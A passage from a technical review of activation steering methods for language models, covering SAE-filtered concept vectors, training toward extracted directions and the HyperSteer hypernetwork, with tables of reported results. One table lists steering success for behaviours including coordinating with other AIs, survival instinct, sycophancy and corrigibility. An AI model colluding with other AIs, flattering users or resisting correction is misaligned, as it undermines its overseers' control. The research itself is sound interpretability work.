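Instead of choosing better texts, one can try to remove the irrelevant differences from the activations. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, did this with an SAE:

1. Run the SAE on the activations of the positive and negative examples.
2. For each SAE feature, compare its average activation in the two groups.
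3. Keep the $k$ features with the largest differences and set the rest to zero.
4. Rebuild the activations from the features that remain, and add back the part that the SAE had failed to reconstruct.
5. Compute a mean difference or fit a linear probe on the rebuilt activations.

The effect on the mean difference is easy to work out. If $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $\bar a_j^{+}$ and $\bar a_j^{-}$ are its averages in the two groups, the filtered vector is

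$$v' = v - \sum_{j \notin K} (\bar a_j^{+} - \bar a_j^{-})\, d_j$$

where $K$ is the set of features kept. The filter removes the features that differ least between the groups, and these contribute least to $v$ individually. It should therefore change a mean difference only slightly, unless a great many small contributions add up. It also can't remove a shared trait such as a cheerful tone, since a trait that differs strongly between the groups is exactly what the filter keeps.

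A probe should benefit more from the filter. In the earlier example with a bridge number and a formality number, the ideal classifier uses formality to cancel noise. If an SAE had separate features for the bridge and for formality, the formality feature would have the same average activation in both groups, so the filter would drop it. The probe could then no longer use formality and would point in the same direction as the mean difference.

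Zhao and colleagues tested six behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 prompts for each. Their success rate is how much steering raises the share of answers that show the desired behaviour. They tried four values of $k$ from 1,000 to 10,000, and the filtered columns below give our averages over the four.

| Behaviour | Probe | Filtered probe | Mean difference | Filtered mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
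| Coordinating with other AIs | 24% | 8% | 38% | 40.5% |
| Refusal | 32% | 32% | 34% | 29% |
| Sycophancy | 16% | 18% | 16% | 22.5% |
| Survival instinct | 10% | 6% | 14% | 19% |
| Preferring small immediate rewards | 8% | 11% | 2% | 6% |
| Corrigibility | 14% | 9.5% | 14% | 13.5% |
| Average | 17.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 21.8% |

On average, filtering helped the mean difference a little and hurt the probe, the opposite of what our example predicts. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, because one answer changes the score for a single behaviour by 2 points and each average covers only 300 prompts. Zhao and colleagues report a clearer advantage because they compare the best of the four settings with the unfiltered vector. The averages would then be 25.7% for the filtered mean difference and 18.3% for the filtered probe, but picking the best of four noisy results raises the score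 even when the filter does nothing.

They also amplified the discarded features before computing the vector, and success rates generally fell. This supports their view that those features are mostly noise, but it is weak evidence that removing them at their ordinary size helps, because amplifying almost any irrelevant part of the activations would probably do harm.

They steered at layer 25 of 32, later than the middle layers where Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effects in Llama 2. That may be why success rates were low for every method. Their comparison leaves out gradient-trained vectors and other ways of filtering, such as the matrix decomposition of Xenos and colleagues. The decomposition has much stronger evidence behind it and doesn't require an SAE for the model, though its inventors tested it on different behaviours.

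### Training towards an extracted direction

Extraction can also provide the target for training. Take two prompts that differ by one word, such as "You are patient" and "You are impatient", each followed by the same question. The difference between their activations gives a reference direction $r$. Gradient descent then fits an intervention so that applying it moves the activations towards $r$ and reversing it moves them away. If $\delta_{+}$ and $\delta_{-}$ are the two shifts, a suitable loss is

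$$\mathcal{L} = \cos(\delta_{+}, r)\,\cos(\delta_{-}, r)$$

The loss is lowest, at −1, when the two shifts point in exactly opposite directions along $r$. If applying the intervention gives a cosine of 0.6 and reversing it gives −0.5, the loss is −0.3. If both shifts go the same way, the loss is positive, and training pushes them toward opposite directions.

This method needs only two words and some templates, so nobody has to write or check examples of the behaviour. But the loss, like a plain mean difference, is based on activations, and changing those may not change the answers. Training could lower the loss by moving activations along directions that later layers ignore. The loss therefore needs further terms, one that penalizes incoherent text and one that encourages the probability of the intended answer to rise and fall with the steering strength. These terms make the method depend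 on the model's outputs as well. How it compares with a vector trained on full answers to the same behaviour is an open question.

A simpler hybrid would be to start gradient training at the mean difference instead of at zero or a random point. We have not found a published test of this either, but the results above suggest that the amount of the extracted direction left after training would depend on the learning rate. By our earlier estimate, SSV's settings let the vector move a distance of about 9. If it had started from a mean difference of length 275, it would have finished almost where it began and scored much like the mean difference. The retuned vector of Wu, Yu and colleagues could move about 35 before multiplication by the steering factor, which is farther than the typical length of the vectors they trained. Training could then have replaced the starting direction almost entirely.

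With plenty of data, the starting direction may not matter much. Bao and colleagues started from random directions and still got the best scores for a single direction. A good starting direction should matter more with one or two examples, because many vectors then fit the data and only some of them work on other prompts. Dunefsky and Cohan's single-example vectors would be a good test of this, since many of them transferred poorly.

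### One network for many concepts

Training a separate vector for each concept makes no use of what the concepts have in common. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one network to turn a description of any concept into a steering vector. Such a network is called a hypernetwork because its output serves as a parameter of another model.

The network starts as a copy of the model to be steered, without its last layers. It reads the description, and a small added component turns the network's activation at the final token into the vector. The steered model adds this vector to its residual stream, and the same plain next-token loss as before measures how well it predicts an example answer with the concept. The gradient passes back through the frozen steered model and trains the network instead of a single vector.

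Sun and colleagues built three versions. The simplest takes only the concept description as input, so it produces one fixed vector per concept. Another also takes the text of the user's prompt. The third uses the steered model's activations on that prompt, so it produces a new vector for each prompt. They used about 16,000 concept descriptions from AxBench, each with 72 prompts, or roughly 1.15 million training examples. At AxBench's price of under a cent per concept, the data would cost less than $160.

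The table gives steering scores at layer 20 for 500 concepts that were in the network's training data and 500 that were not. The RePS scores come from Wu, Yu and colleagues.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, new concepts | Gemma-2-2B, training concepts | Gemma-2-9B, new concepts | Gemma-2-9B, training concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.762 | 0.731 | 1.091 | 1.075 |
| Mean difference | – | 0.178 | – | 0.322 |
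| ReFT-r1 | – | 0.509 | – | 0.630 |
| RePS vector | – | 0.606 | – | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.373 | 0.512 | 0.633 | 0.751 |
| HyperSteer, description and prompt | 0.480 | 0.547 | 0.760 | 0.842 |
| HyperSteer, description and activations | 0.608 | 0.742 | 0.934 | 1.091 |

The mean difference, ReFT-r1 and RePS need examples of each concept, so they have no scores for new concepts. HyperSteer needs only a description of the concept. On concepts it wasn't trained on, its best version scored about the same as RePS vectors trained on 72 pairs per concept. The two sets of concepts differ, but prompting scored nearly the same on both, so they are probably about equally hard.

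The description-only version is the fairest one to compare with a steering vector, because it also adds the same vector for every prompt. On new concepts, it scored about twice as high as a mean difference made from 144 examples of the concept. It matched ReFT-r1 on the larger model but scored lower on the smaller one. Training on other concepts evidently helped the network more than AxBench's examples helped the mean difference, though those examples were not well matched.

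Reading the activations raised HyperSteer's scores on new concepts by 0.235 and 0.301, but its network must then run again for every prompt. The largest version of the network has 20 layers, compared with 26 in Gemma-2-2B, so running it takes far more computation than adding a stored vector. Prompting needs the same input, a description, and still did better on new concepts, where HyperSteer reached 80% of prompting's score on the smaller model and 86% on the larger.

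The network needs thousands of concepts to work this well. Sun and colleagues trained it on between 10 and 16,000 descriptions and found that scores on new concepts rose roughly with the logarithm of that number, so each doubling added about the same amount. Training the network takes much more compute than training one ReFT-r1 direction. But the compute per concept needed to reach a given loss fell as they added concepts, while for ReFT-r1 it stayed about constant, so the network becomes more compute-efficient for large collections.

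The new and old concepts both come from SAE feature descriptions, so the scores don't show whether the network could produce a useful vector for sycophancy or patience from a description alone. Sun and colleagues name the narrow range of concepts as a key limitation. Yang and colleagues include HyperSteer in their 2026 evaluation suite, along with a later method called FLAS. Given a concept's description, FLAS learns a velocity for every point in activation space instead of a single vector, so the direction of the push can change as the activation moves.

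An ablation by Sun and colleagues suggests a way to combine training more closely with extraction. They trained the description-only network to copy the ReFT-r1 directions that AxBench had already fitted, using a loss based on cosine similarity and distance. On a small test set, it scored 0.375 on new concepts, and the version trained on example answers scored 0.340. A network can therefore learn from finished vectors about as well as from text. Mean-difference vectors, particularly Xenos and colleagues' filtered kind, would be much quicker to produce by the thousand than ReFT-r1 directions, but a network trained to copy them would probably have the same weaknesses.
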